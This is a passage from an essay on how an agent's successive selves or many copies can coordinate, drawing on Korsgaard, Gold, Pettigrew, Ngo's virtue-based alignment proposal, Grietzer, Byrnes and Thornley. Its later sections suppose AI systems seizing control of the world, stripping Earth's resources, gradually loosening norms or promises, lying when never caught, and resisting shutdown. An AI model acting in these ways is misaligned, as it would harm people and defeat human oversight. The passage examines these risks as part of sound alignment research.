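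The two explanations of the alcoholic's sobriety lead to different predictions if she is sure to forget the evening. Bénabou and Tirole's weak-willed smoker gives in when unlikely to remember the lapse. If the alcoholic refuses a drink because of her identity, forgetting should make no difference.

### How an identity could replace prediction

An instance that tries to predict its successors has to consider what each of them believes about the next. Game theorists often deal with this endless chain by assuming common knowledge of rationality, meaning that all players are rational, all know this, and so on. A bounded agent may have no grounds for that assumption.

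The post proposes that the agent have a self-model with some feature that stands out, such as complete sobriety. Each of the agent's selves feels bound to respect that feature and expects the others to respect it too. Monday's self can then start a long project without asking what Tuesday's self believes about Wednesday's. Because the chain of beliefs stops after two layers, an identity should, according to the post, need less computation than a full game-theoretic analysis.

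An identity of this kind works as a Schelling fence, a conspicuous line that separate decision-makers keep to because each expects the others to. Two armies that cannot negotiate might both stop at a river because it is the obvious place to stop. "No alcohol" is a similarly obvious line. A limit of three drinks a week might do the alcoholic little harm if all her selves kept to it, but the same is true of two or four, so no self has much reason to expect the others to settle on three.

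Schelling fences mostly help people who cannot communicate, but they can also help selves who can leave each other notes, because a note is useful only to a self who trusts it. Dean could write "work hard tomorrow" before going to bed early, but he would still doubt that tomorrow's Dean would obey.

The post offers this as a conjecture. Proving it would mean showing that, for some class of agents whose instances each do their best given their beliefs, there is a shared identity that the instances can be seen as respecting and that lets them stop calculating what the others believe. In the model where the agent chooses 2, 1 or 0 each day, any repeating sequence would be a trivial identity, similar to a person's daily routine. A more useful identity would have to cover days unlike any the agent had met before, so the model would need a measure of how similar two choices or two instances are.

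The model would also need to include beliefs about beliefs. Economists have a theory of such beliefs for ordinary games, but someone would have to adapt it to selves who can only look forward in time. Finally, the theorem would need a better account of which threats an agent would carry out against itself.

Even with these additions, such a theorem might prove less than the proposal claims. It would show that one can describe certain consistent agents as having an identity. An agent that chose 2 every day after a long calculation would fit the description "an agent that always chooses 2" just as well as one that never calculated. To show that identity produces consistency, one would also have to show that the instances use their identity to decide.

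### The self before the coin toss

If the proposal is right, it could explain how an agent cooperates with its counterfactual selves, which a track record cannot explain. According to the post, selves who have seen different things still have a common ancestor. In Nesov's problem, this is the self that existed before the toss, and both the heads self and the tails self inherit its preferences and its way of deciding. Under UDT 1.0, they cooperate by acting as that ancestor would have wanted. The post suggests that the ancestor is the identity they share, and that a theory of identity would therefore generalise UDT 1.0.

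On this reading, the tails self only has to ask whether an agent like itself pays Omega, and it doesn't need a promise from the heads self.

This explains how the two selves could arrive at the same answer, but not why the answer should be to pay. Their ancestor might equally have left them with a firm habit of refusing any deal that offers nothing in return. They would then share an identity and still forgo a policy worth $4,950. An identity that leads them to pay has to include the updateless rule, or something close to it, and has to stay the same after each self learns how the coin landed. If the tails self starts to think of "an agent like me" as "an agent that has seen tails", it no longer has a reason to act for the heads self.

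A common identity can't consist only of traits that every copy expresses in the same way. Dai's two copies win only if they pick different letters, and such traits would make them pick the same one. The identity must therefore include at least part of a policy, and it saves computation only if a few simple rules or dispositions cover a great many situations.

### One life to lead

Philosophers had already asked what could make a series of selves one agent. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time. Christine Korsgaard replied in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) that even if he were right, people would have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent.

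She begins with what makes a person one agent at a single moment. When surgeons cut the nerves that join the two halves of a person's brain, the halves can work separately in some experiments. If they disagreed about what to do and each sent its own orders to the limbs, neither would achieve anything, because they have only one body to act with. They would have to agree. A person also deliberates as though someone over and above their desires were choosing which to act on, and this requires the person to identify with some way of choosing.

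Korsgaard extends the argument to a whole life. Careers and friendships take years, so the successive selves that occupy a body need one another's cooperation. She writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," which reverses the usual view that people lead one life because they are one person. She compares a person to a state. A nation becomes a state by adopting procedures for settling conflicts and making decisions, which its citizens can do without discovering any deeper fact that unites them.

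Korsgaard concludes that the idea of a merely present self has no clear content for an agent. Even a trivial action takes some time, and someone who identifies with a plan of life needs a future in order to be who they are now. If she is right, it is a mistake to picture an agent's present and future selves as rival players. Someone who asks why today's self should cooperate with tomorrow's assumes that today's self already has reasons that don't depend on tomorrow.

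This seems too strong for cases of temptation. The hyperbolic agent on day 10 must look far enough ahead to take the 10 units, but this doesn't commit it to looking two days further. The argument from a shared body also depends on the kind of agent. Korsgaard accepts that technology could change the basic unit of action, and a program that can run as many copies at once has less obvious boundaries than a person.

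Her later book *Self-Constitution* (2009) argues that nobody can act at all without identifying with a general principle. As Hinchman (2010) sets out the reasoning in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, an agent must be able to distinguish itself from the impulse that moves it. Someone who willed each action for that occasion only could not draw this distinction, and would be merely a heap of unrelated impulses. Hinchman objects that this argument assumes that only a shared principle could unite an agent's selves. Michael Bratman had raised a similar doubt, asking why someone couldn't make a decision about the future and simply trust themselves to reconsider it sensibly if the question came up.

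### Plans without a principle

Plans are central to Bratman's account of agency over time. They refer back to earlier intentions and forward to later actions, and each step makes the next one easier. They are useful only if they are fairly stable. According to Hinchman, Bratman thinks a person who forms an intention must expect that she won't regret carrying it out and will regret abandoning it. The alcoholic's resolution passes this test, because tomorrow she will be glad if she refuses the drink and sorry if she doesn't.

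In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, an agent's present and future selves fail to act as one. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin will make you ill for a day or two but do no lasting harm. He can read your intentions, and he pays in the morning whether or not you later drink. By noon you will have the money and no reason to drink, so it seems you can't form the intention at midnight.

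Hinchman changes the case to show that a lack of regret isn't enough to make an intention possible. Suppose you have an important lecture to prepare, and reconsidering whether to drink would be worse for you than the illness. You would then regret reconsidering, and you wouldn't regret carrying out the intention. Hinchman thinks you still couldn't form the intention, because your lack of regret would have nothing to do with any reason for drinking. In his view, an intention has authority only if the later self can reasonably trust the self that formed it.

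Selves can therefore coordinate by trusting a particular plan, without a general picture of who they are. This is enough for a study timetable or a diet, but someone has to have made the plan. An identity can also guide an agent in situations that nobody foresaw. Someone who thinks of herself as keeping her word has some idea of what to do when she first meets Omega. The toxin puzzle shows that such an identity can be demanding. An updateless agent would drink the toxin at noon, since a million dollars is worth a day or two of illness, but an ordinary person would have to care enough about keeping her resolutions to make herself ill for no further gain.

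### The person as a team

In *Guard against temptation* (2021), the philosopher Natalie Gold develops the question "what does an agent like me do?" into a theory of willpower. Her main example is a person having biscuits with her coffee. Beforehand and afterwards, she prefers one biscuit to none, and none to two. Once she has eaten the first, she prefers two to one, and one to none. If she reasons backwards, she can foresee that one biscuit will lead to two, so she eats none, even though all her selves prefer one to none.

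Gold's solution is team reasoning, which other theorists developed to explain cooperation in groups. A member of a team asks what the team should do, then does her own part. Similarly, the self who has just eaten a biscuit can ask what the whole person, over time, should do. If stopping at one is best for the person, that self's part is not to eat another.

This takes more than concern for one's other selves. Gold, in *Putting Willpower into Decision Theory*, imagines Jo, who has two days to study for an exam. Each day of study costs her 3 in discomfort and passing is worth 10, but she passes only if she studies on both days. The total for all her selves is 4 if she studies on both days, −3 if she studies on one and 0 if she rests throughout. On the first day, Jo may care only about the total and still have good reason to rest, because studying is a waste if the second day's self doesn't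 carry on. If she thinks that self will take the team's view with probability p, she should study when

4p − 3(1 − p) > 0,

which means when p is above 3/7. If instead each day of study earned 5 on its own, a single day would add 2 to the total whatever happened on the other. Concern for the total would then be enough.

A resolution can help by letting the first day's self work out the plan once and leave it in memory, so that the next day's self only has to carry it out. Remembering the resolution may also prompt the next day's self to think of herself as the person who made it. If this raised p from 0.3 to 0.5, the expected value of studying on the first day would rise from −0.9 to 0.5, and Jo would start. But a self who considers only what she wants at the moment will see that an earlier self made the resolution to thwart her, and will ignore it.

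There is some evidence that identifying with later selves affects choices. Gold reports that Bartels and Rips found in 2010 that people who felt more connected to their future selves were more willing to wait for a larger reward. In later experiments, people became less patient when researchers weakened this feeling. These results don't show that people follow a shared rule because each self expects the others to follow it, which the LessWrong conjecture requires.

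### When later selves have other values

In Gold's account of temptation, the person's overall judgement stays the same and only the momentary self wavers. Gold treats lasting changes of mind as a separate problem, and warns that people can confuse temptation with a lasting change. For example, someone who wants a second biscuit may persuade herself that she has become a person who eats two.

Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who is a socialist but expects to lose his ideals as he grows older. Ferrero (2022) uses this case in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents* to distinguish two kinds of identity over time. The nobleman's life is continuous from youth to old age, so the old man is liable for the young man's debts. But the two are not integrated in Ferrero's sense, because they don't share a practical standpoint, a view of what they stand for that guides what they do. Each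 would have to deal with the other much as he would deal with a different person.

If the nobleman's views change gradually, the boundaries between his selves are harder to draw. In middle age he might still support some of the projects of his youth and expect to keep some of his current ones in old age, even though the young man and the old man have no projects in common. Each self can then share an identity with its neighbours without the first sharing one with the last. The question "What does an agent like me do?" may have an answer for each decade of his life but no single answer that covers all of it.

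Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, suggests that an agent should aggregate the values of its different selves instead of looking for an identity they share. For example, Fernando's pension scheme offers to give 10 per cent of his pension to effective charities once he retires, and he can never withdraw if he accepts. He likes the idea now but expects that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. He can't use his present identity to decide, because he knows it will change. Pettigrew would have him use a weighted average of the two selves' values.

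Suppose Fernando now values the donation at 10 and the gift to his children at 4, while his retired self will value them at 3 and 8. If his present self gets weight w and his retired self 1 − w, the donation is worth 3 + 7w and the gift 8 − 4w. He should accept if w is above 5/11. The method gives a definite answer only if one can compare the strength of different selves' preferences and decide how much each self should count. Pettigrew devotes much of the book to these two problems.

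Aggregation also doesn't guarantee that later selves will follow the plan. Gold reports that Pettigrew compares a person to a collective whose members take turns in charge. Whoever is in charge must consider everyone's preferences but may give their own extra weight. If each Fernando gives himself a weight of 0.6, the young one values the donation at 7.2 and the gift at 5.6, so he accepts. The retired one values the donation at 5.8 and the gift at 6.4, so he would cancel if he could. With fixed equal weights, both would choose the donation. Pettigrew denies that being open to exploitation shows that someone is irrational, so he need not regard such a reversal as a mistake. But the reversal still makes the agent dynamically inconsistent, which a shared identity is supposed to prevent.

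The two approaches suit different problems. The alcoholic's selves agree about sobriety except when one of them wants a drink, so she has an identity to return to. Fernando's selves each have good reasons to disagree, and if the young Fernando declared his own values binding on both, he would be settling the dispute in his own favour.

### When an identity fixes a bad routine

A shared identity can lead an agent's selves to coordinate on the wrong behaviour. In the LessWrong post, Charlie thinks of herself as hard-working. She would get more done if she went to bed early tonight, but she was up late yesterday and has achieved little today, so an early night would make her feel guilty. She stays up, and the next day she is in the same position. Her problem is that none of her selves is willing to be the one who rests, not that she distrusts her later selves, as Dean does.

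Suppose she gets 6 units of work done each day by staying up late. If she went to bed early tonight, she would do only 4 today but 7 every day after that, making up the loss within two days. But tonight's self would get less done than any of the others, and she judges whether she is hard-working one day at a time.

One remedy is to define the identity more broadly. If Charlie saw herself as someone who gets her work done, she could go to bed without feeling guilty. But a broader identity makes excuses easier. An alcoholic who thinks of herself as someone who looks after her health might decide that one drink would do her good. Ferrero warns that a standpoint general enough to accommodate every change may have hardly any content.

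Gold's approach gives a better answer, which is to sleep. Charlie can ask what she should do over the whole month, and then what that means for tonight. To reach the answer, though, she has to compare routines and predict whether her later selves will keep to the new one, and an identity was meant to save her that kind of work. She can still avoid most of it by reviewing her routine occasionally and following it without question in between. But her idea of being hard-working gives her no reason to do the review. If someone offered to make her care less about late nights, she would probably refuse, for the same reason Gandhi refuses the pill.

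### Which identity a history supports

The alcoholic's selves also have to agree on what their identity is, and their past may not settle it. Suppose she has been sober for a hundred days, none of which was a special occasion. Her record fits both "I don't drink" and "I drink only on special occasions", but only the second rule allows champagne at a wedding. If some of her selves follow the first rule and expect the others to follow the second, they no longer share a rule that each can rely on the others to follow.

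The idea of a Schelling fence suggests one reply, which is that selves will settle on whichever rule stands out. "Never" is simpler than any rule with exceptions, and one person's selves are more likely than strangers to find the same rule obvious, because they share memories and habits of thought. This works well enough for sobriety, but less well for aims such as being a good friend, where no rule is obviously the simplest. Temptation can also change which rule seems obvious, as when Bénabou and Tirole's dieters find reasons to call an ordinary day a hard one. An agent can reduce the ambiguity by stating its identity before it is tempted, as the alcoholic does when she tells her friends that she never drinks.

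### Why keep the identity?

At the party, the alcoholic may ask herself why she should go on being someone who doesn't drink, and answer, "Because that's who I am." Ferrero argues that this answer begs the question. If she means only that she is continuous with the woman who gave up drinking, she is right, but she would be just as continuous with that woman if she drank. If she means that she shares that woman's standpoint, she is right only if she endorses it now, and whether to endorse it is the question she is asking. Her earlier self can only invite her to continue not drinking.

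She might appeal instead to the benefits of staying sober. But benefits are reasons only relative to someone's ends, and Gold points out that the alcoholic's ends depend on whether she thinks as the person over time or as the self at the party. She can't choose between these perspectives by reasoning about means and ends, because that reasoning has to start from the ends of one or the other. The appeal to benefits works in the model with 2, 1 and 0, because all the instances want the same total and would all lose if they stopped coordinating. It fails for the hyperbolic agent on day 10, whose ends conflict with the ones it had on day 0.

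Korsgaard replies that the alcoholic must identify with something to act at all. Even if Korsgaard is right and Hinchman is wrong, the alcoholic doesn't have to identify with sobriety. She could see herself as someone who takes her pleasures as they come. Ferrero accepts that people can refuse to integrate their lives, and cites Galen Strawson, who thinks many people would be better off living as a succession of separate selves.

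These replies would not persuade a self who has stopped identifying with her other selves and wants something different. They are more persuasive to a self who still identifies with the others, because she counts the later benefits as her own. Most people identify with their other selves most of the time. Ferrero observes that they share a standpoint from one moment to the next without thinking about it, and question it only after a great change or in a crisis. The alcoholic can therefore do more for her sobriety before the party than during it, by reminding herself of her resolution and the life she wants, so that the self who is offered the drink still thinks of that life as her own.

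## Shared virtues

The alcoholic's resolution not to drink applies to little besides drinking. She also has to decide whether to repay a loan, admit a mistake or sit with a sick friend, and she can't make a separate resolution for everything that might come up. A virtue applies to many more situations, including ones nobody foresaw. An honest person notices when someone has misunderstood her, wants to put it right and does so, without needing a list of lies she won't tell.

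A virtue could help an agent's selves coordinate because each already has the same disposition and can tell from its own situation when the virtue applies. To act honestly, a self needs to know whether it believes what it is about to say, but not what the other selves are planning. The others can then predict that it will tell the truth without working out what it believes about them.

### A promise that falls due for another self

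Suppose a shop uses a software agent to buy its stock. On Monday, one instance of the agent asks a supplier for goods worth 150 to the shop and promises to pay 100 for them on Friday. The goods cost the supplier 60 to make, so both sides would gain. The supplier is about to retire, nobody else will hear of the deal, and the sum is too small to take to court. On Friday, another instance finds the goods on the shelf and the promise in the records, and must decide whether to pay.

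If Friday's instance works out afresh which action leaves the shop better off, it keeps the money, because the shop already has the goods and paying would cost 100 and gain nothing. If the supplier thinks the agent will pay with probability p, delivering is worth 100p − 60 to him, so he delivers only if p is above 0.6. He can foresee that he won't be paid, so he sends nothing, and the shop misses a gain of 50. Both instances wanted more money for the shop, and neither was impatient. They failed because Friday's instance considered only what would happen from Friday onwards.

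Now suppose that every instance values honesty and counts breaking any promise the agent has made as a loss of more than 100. Friday's instance reads the record and pays. A supplier who knows this delivers, and the shop gains 50. An updateless agent would get the same result, because a policy of paying is worth 50 and a policy of keeping the money is worth nothing. But its Friday instance would have to compare the policies using its earlier beliefs, while the honest instance only has to find the promise and keep it.

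Honesty saves even more calculation when many copies of the agent trade at once. Suppose a copy owes a supplier 100, and a default, if discovered, would cost the other copies 1,000 in lost trade. A copy that recalculates will pay if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 10 per cent. One copy may estimate 8 per cent and another 15, so suppliers have to guess each copy's estimate, and the copies have to guess how carefully the others are protecting their shared reputation. If the copies are honest, everyone needs to know only whether the agent promised to pay.

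The virtue also guides the instances that act before Friday. Monday's instance won't offer terms that Friday's can't meet. If Wednesday's instance learns that the bank will be closed on Friday, it can pay early or warn the supplier, although the promise mentioned neither.

But a virtue only guides action in situations that call for it. In Nesov's problem, honesty gives the tails self no reason to hand over $100, because nobody promised Omega anything.

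Selves that share a virtue can still coordinate badly. In *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, Charlie's selves are all hard-working, and none is willing to be the one who rests. Honest selves seldom have this problem, because one self can usually keep its word without making another break its word.

### Settling who is acting

In The Metagame's *The Case For Virtue Ethics In The Age of AGI*, Richard Ngo, a former AI safety researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that one has to work out who is acting before working out how to act. Someone who plans for the future needs an identity that will make her later selves feel continuous with her and loyal to her plans. Ngo thinks that telling individuals to choose each action by its consequences puts agency in the wrong place, like telling each ten-second slice of a person to choose that way. Friday's instance behaves like one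 of these slices. Its arithmetic is correct, but it treats itself as the whole agent, when the supplier was dealing with an agent that exists all week.

This claim about an agent's own selves resembles Korsgaard's view that a person has practical reasons to regard herself as one agent. Ngo extends it to societies. He suggests that justice and other moral ideas hold a society together so that it can act coherently, much as loyalty to one's plans holds a person together. He also thinks it can be fair for people to benefit or suffer from what their ancestors did, just as it is fair for Friday's instance to pay for what Monday's instance ordered. A critic replied that nobody chooses to be born in a country that made bad decisions fifty years earlier, and Ngo agreed that one shouldn't write such people off. The comparison is weaker here because, unlike a ten-second slice of an agent, which hardly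 has a life, a citizen has one apart from the nation's.

Ngo concludes that something closer to virtue ethics is a far better approach than judging acts by their consequences. This doesn't follow from the point about identity alone, because even if Friday's instance sees itself as part of an agent that lasts all week, that agent could still choose its policy entirely by the consequences, as an updateless agent does. Ngo grants that his view is consistent with consequentialism in one sense but not in another, and expects a careful enough account to dissolve the dispute.

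### Virtues for many copies

In *Aligning to Virtues* (2026), Ngo suggests that AI companies train their systems towards virtues such as integrity, honour, kindness and a sense of duty. An AI that values certain outcomes has a reason to gain power to bring them about, which sets it against people who want other outcomes or don't trust it. An AI that follows fixed rules is safer but less flexible, and something harmless for one AI to do might be very harmful if a million did it. An AI that obeys its users will harm other people if its users tell it to. Ngo would not want politicians of any of these kinds to govern him, and would prefer politicians with the virtues he suggests for AI.

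Ngo thinks of virtues as traits that let many agents cooperate while reinforcing one another's virtues. Honest copies of an AI can trust each other instead of fighting, and they can give each other incentives to stay honest. For example, copies of the shop's agent might stop relying on notes from any copy that had lied, so a copy would gain less by lying. Ngo believes this makes virtues a much more scalable way to align many copies than the alternatives, but says the account needs a lot more work.

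Ngo also expects virtues to last. Someone who judges acts by their consequences can talk herself into a white lie much more easily than someone strongly committed to honesty. He infers that an AI that starts out virtuous will more easily keep its values when people try to train it to do harm. If so, the virtues would be reflectively stable, and companies might be able to let outsiders retrain their systems without much risk of misuse.

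Ngo's remaining arguments concern only what companies should aim for. He says that virtues adapt to circumstances better than rules do, that they let an AI use what it knows about its situation, and that people agree about them more than about other values. All of this could be true even if virtues did nothing to unite an agent's selves. A trait can also unite copies and still be a bad one to train into them, as loyalty to one another would be in a gang of thieves. The main drawback he names is that virtues leave an AI more room for judgement, which makes it harder for developers to tell whether their training has worked.

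### Promoting honesty honestly

An honest agent still has to decide how much being honest today matters compared with being honest later. Peli Grietzer proposes a rule for this in *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026). Grietzer argues that rational people carry on practices such as mathematics, friendship or art, rather than directing their actions at final goals. Each practice has its own standards, which develop as people follow them. A mathematician promotes good mathematics by doing good mathematics. Grietzer's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly".

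The formula works only where good work tends to lead to more good work. Grietzer takes this idea from the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that the best results belong to a larger story and generate many further results. The best mathematics someone could do today is therefore usually also the most useful to mathematics in the long run. There are exceptions. For example, if a billionaire promised $100 billion to research once a leading mathematician did some long division by hand, doing the long division would help mathematics more than proving a fine theorem.

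Grietzer treats kindness and honesty as practices that apply to everything a person does. Someone devoted to kindness wants there to be more of it in future, but pursues this only by kind means. To put this in a formula, let x(a) be the honesty of an action a, and X the total honesty of the agent's later actions. The agent picks the action with the highest

V(a) = f(x(a)) + g(E[X | a]),

where f and g both have an upper limit, and the limit on g is lower. Suppose f runs from 0 to 10 and g from 0 to 3. A fully honest answer scores 10 on f and an outright lie scores 0. The agent will never tell that lie, even to secure a lifetime of honesty, because the future can add at most 3. But it might give a slightly evasive answer that scores 9 if this would add 2 to g.

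An agent that only tried to maximise its honest acts would lie today if the lie led to enough honesty later. Its selves couldn't trust each other, because a note from Monday's instance to Friday's might be such a lie. Under Grietzer's rule, Friday's instance can believe the note. The same structure matters when people work together. Grietzer cites the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright's argument that scientists who cared only about maximising truth would predictably resort to fraud.

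The rule doesn't remove every conflict between selves, because it treats the acting instance's own act differently from later ones. Suppose a lie on Tuesday would lead to a lot of honesty later. Tuesday's instance refuses to tell it, because the lie would lower its score on f by 10. For Monday's instance, the lie is one of many later acts and counts only towards g, so it would rather Tuesday's instance lied. If Monday's instance could edit the agent's code to make this happen, it would leave the code alone if the rating treated arranging a lie as no better than telling one. But if the rating covered only whether the edit itself deceives anyone, it would make the edit, and the agent would not be reflectively consistent. Under this rule, honesty is therefore stable only if it also covers what an agent sets up its later selves to do.

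Grietzer gives another reason to expect such virtues to last. An agent may set up a part of itself to serve a goal, and that part may then grow and take over. Grietzer's example is a democratic government that creates a secret police to kill opponents of democracy. Each time the police report finding an agitator, the government gives them more money, until they distort the policy they were meant to serve. A government that promoted democracy only by democratic means would never have created them. Similarly, a standard such as honesty can apply to every part of an agent and every step it takes, so training that rewards honest steps strengthens the standard throughout. This argument about how training should work has no experiment to support it. A reader of The Gradient's *The reasonable effectiveness of virtue* thought that "promote x x-ingly" captured something real, but wouldn't go as far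 as calling this kind of reasoning natural for AI systems.

### Whether stable values would be enough

A reader objected to Ngo that people don't need loyalty to past plans if their final values stay much the same, because a later self who reconsidered the plan would come up with a similar or better one. Someone who foresees that power will corrupt her values can also work out, by thinking about consequences, that she should take precautions such as avoiding power.

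The shop's agent breaks its word even though its values don't change between Monday and Friday. Friday's instance finds a better plan for the shop, and the supplier expects this, so there is no deal. Stable values are therefore enough only if the agent also chooses its policy in advance. In that case the objection refutes the claim that agents need virtues, but a bounded agent may still find honesty much easier than comparing policies.

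An agent also needs some way to choose its virtues. When a commenter on *Aligning to Virtues* asked where new virtues would come from, Ngo proposed a mixture of methods, including deferring to the processes that produced people's existing virtues, letting different people try different virtues in different AIs, and reasoning about what each virtue would lead to. The commenter asked whether an AI that did this reasoning would need to value outcomes. Ngo replied that it depends on definitions, because anyone who loves another person will naturally try to achieve good outcomes for them. On this view, an agent with virtues still cares about consequences and will often have goals as well.

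### What the words leave open

Other commenters doubted that people agree about virtues as much as Ngo thinks. One asked whom an AI should be kind to and what it should be dutiful towards, and pointed out that some ideas of honour lead to killings. Another said that people disagree enormously about how to apply the words they agree on. A third thought that much of the agreement comes from people needing to live and work together, and would weaken if advanced AI made them independent of one another.

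These are serious problems for anyone choosing what to train an AI towards. They matter less for coordination among copies of one AI, because the copies only have to agree with each other, not with all of humanity. Copies with the same program and training will probably understand honesty in much the same way, and they don't need to agree perfectly. If the supplier delivers a day late, some copies may think the promise still binds them and others may think it has lapsed, but he will keep delivering as long as he expects more than 60 per cent of them to pay.

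Temptation makes the ambiguity worse. One commenter warned that virtues are easy to reframe, so an agent can call it justice to attack someone who broke his word, or benevolence to rule over outsiders. The shop's copies could all persuade themselves that the late delivery released them from their obligation, and the supplier would then get nothing from any of them. Shared training would not prevent this, since it would give all the copies the same excuse. The commenter argued that consequentialism discourages such reframing because an agent that distorts its picture of a situation will do worse by its own standards.

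### Rivals with fewer scruples

One commenter, a self-described consequentialist, raised the more practical difficulty that competition will decide what happens in a world with many powerful AIs, and that an AI committed to playing fair is at a disadvantage against one that will do whatever it takes. This is a difficulty for the choice of target rather than for cooperation between the selves of a single agent, which are not usually trying to defeat each other.

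Whether the honest agent loses depends on what others can find out about it. If suppliers can tell honest buyers from dishonest ones, an honest buyer makes 50 on each deal and a dishonest one makes nothing. If they can't, they will deliver to everyone as long as more than 60 per cent of buyers are honest. Honest buyers then still make 50, but dishonest ones make 150 and may come to dominate the market. A commenter sympathetic to Ngo saw this problem and suggested that researchers would need to verify an AI's honesty by studying its internal workings.

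Grietzer gives a more modest answer to the problem of competition. The most effective engineering managers may be ruthless, but a nice manager can become much more effective without becoming less nice, because many good techniques don't require ruthlessness. A virtue therefore need not stop an agent from improving, though the nice manager may still not outperform the ruthless one. In a short struggle that only one side survives, she may not have time to learn the techniques.

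### Putting a virtue into an agent

Another objection, from one commenter on *Aligning to Virtues*, is that nobody can install a virtue from outside, because a virtue is part of how an agent sees itself and the agent has to choose it. On this view, an AI that understands its situation will notice the pressure to adopt the virtue. If it has integrity, it will resist that pressure, though it may still adopt the virtue for its own reasons. If it has no integrity, the virtue will mean nothing. The commenter partly answered the objection by saying that having a virtuous father had shaped their own character. People often adopt virtues from parents they didn't choose and later endorse them. An AI might do the same, though its endorsement proves little if training produced that too.

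In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes examines in detail how the process might work. He imagines an AI that learns as the human brain does, with programmers who can choose what it finds rewarding. He describes two ways someone might come to take pride in knowing about wine. Bob's friends may admire wine experts, so he seeks their approval by becoming one. Or Bob may simply love wine, come to admire other people who love it, and then be proud to resemble them.

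Byrnes prefers the route that starts from the agent's own likes. An AI that learned honesty by seeking approval would probably learn to seem honest first, because that is easier and earns the same approval. An AI that disliked being confused might come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and then take pride in doing so itself. Byrnes thinks his own scruples about honesty developed this way. He calls the idea convoluted and is still unsure how the last step works.

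It matters which of these motives an agent ends up with. An AI kept honest only by fear of exposure would stop being honest once it was clever enough never to be caught. It would not pay the retiring supplier, since nobody else will hear about the deal. Byrnes notices that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught. But he also fears being caught in lies that the other person wouldn't mind, and it hardly bothers him to disagree in public with someone who will think less of him for it. He concludes that he is honest mainly out of pride, and that such a motive can persist despite great differences in power, but only if the agent has the right kind of motivation to begin with.

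A different commenter accepted that training might instil a virtue, but thought that the ability to do this reliably would make virtues unnecessary. Anyone who could reliably make an AI honest and kind in the intended sense could probably make it value humanity as people would want, and virtues are only a rough proxy for that. Someone replied that people know how to raise children, and even train dogs, to be virtuous, but that it isn't clear what raising a good consequentialist would involve. The first commenter doubted that people are virtuous enough to serve as a model, or that an AI would have the inborn tendencies that make human upbringing work.

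### Goals that crowd virtues out

Byrnes also worries that an AI's goals might slowly override its virtues. The AI he describes has two social drives, one that rewards it when people feel pleasure and one that rewards it when they approve of it. The first drive alone might lead it to strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. The second also makes it proud of being honest, helpful and respectful, which should restrain it. Byrnes thinks the AI needs both drives, and asks whether the balance between them would last.

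He works through the question as a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist imagines an AI that wants a universe full of pleasure and also wants to follow social norms. It might never break a norm but, without intending to, shift the norms a little at a time until they allowed what it wanted. The shop's agent might likewise keep every promise it made but word each one more loosely than the last, until its promises no longer bound it to anything.

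The optimist replies that this assumes an agent with these virtues must be short-sighted. An agent that cares about its effect on the world can look back over a year of promises, see where they are leading and object. Human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it, but a single powerful AI could plan ahead. The pessimist answers that the virtues were supposed to be safe because an agent following them wouldn't aim at outcomes, and now it seems to be doing so. In the optimist's view, an agent can care about both virtues and outcomes, as people do when they think about the story of their lives.

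The optimist also points out that a strong enough desire for pleasure would override everything else, and a weak enough one would have no effect. Somewhere in between, it should have a useful effect without taking over. The pessimist accepts this with reservations, but adds that it is little help if nobody knows the right setting. Byrnes concludes that he was wrong to regard the problem as unsolvable in principle, but he still thinks it could make the plan fail in practice.

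Grietzer's lower limit on g is one way to set the balance, since it prevents any goal about later honesty from outweighing a serious lie today. It doesn't stop the shop's promises from loosening, though, because each new promise is only slightly less honest than the one before, and the limit allows slight losses today. To prevent this, the agent would have to judge each promise against a fixed standard rather than against the last promise.

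### Whether virtuous agents seek power

Power is useful for almost any goal, so many researchers expect an AI with almost any goal to seek it. The researcher Matt MacDermott has asked whether agents driven by virtues would do so too. An agent can tell the truth now without having much power, which is some reason to think that virtue-driven agents would seek less of it. But this depends on how the agent values its virtues. Grietzer observes that an AI that wanted to maximise its transparency over its lifetime might try to seize control of the world to prevent people from later making it less transparent.

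The limits in Grietzer's formula rule out this plan if it involves deceiving anyone, but they don't rule out an AI seizing power openly, announcing its intentions and answering every question about them truthfully. The AI would need other virtues to prevent that, such as respect for other people's choices. Some virtues could even encourage an AI to seize power. One commenter on *Aligning to Virtues* pointed out that people often consider it virtuous to spread their virtues, and a hard-working AI would have a use for more computers.

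Grietzer discusses a similar case, an AI that cares only about promoting mathematics mathematically. It should have no interest in bribing editors or threatening rivals, because those aren't ways of doing mathematics. But it is harder to say what does count. Picking up a pen presumably does, and perhaps taking the bus to the office or searching for new papers. Turning the Earth into computers to finish a proof presumably doesn't, but the line may not be clear from the practice itself. The same problem arises in work that supports other people's practices. An AI marriage therapist for a couple on Mars might treat them with perfect tact while stripping the Earth of resources to become a better therapist. Grietzer answers that the AI must also do its work carefully, kindly, respectfully and peacefully towards everyone the work affects. The therapist would then leave the Earth alone because of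 how it treats people in general, since devotion to the couple would not be enough to stop it.

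## How much consistency an agent needs

Policies, proofs, identities and virtues all take effort or limit an agent's freedom, so it has a reason to adopt them only if it would otherwise lose something. Many researchers think it would lose a great deal. They argue that incoherent agents waste resources, so whatever makes an agent more capable will also make it more coherent. Alex lost $3 to a money pump because his preferences ran in a circle, but these researchers go further than ruling out circular preferences. They think a capable agent will end up acting as though it maximised the expected value of one utility function. If they are right, all of its selves need to share a complete ranking of outcomes; otherwise, much less consistency may be enough.

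### What the theorems assume

In *there are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out and attacks the argument that sufficiently advanced AI systems will act like expected utility maximisers. Its first premise is that "coherence theorems" prove that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it acts like an expected utility maximiser. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced AI systems won't follow dominated strategies. Writers often add that such systems would seek power and resist being switched off.

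Thornley rejects the first premise, because none of the theorems that people cite proves it.

| Result | Starting assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Preferences are complete, transitive, independent and continuous | The agent maximises expected utility |
| Savage | A similar set of conditions, with no probabilities given | The agent maximises expected utility under some probabilities |
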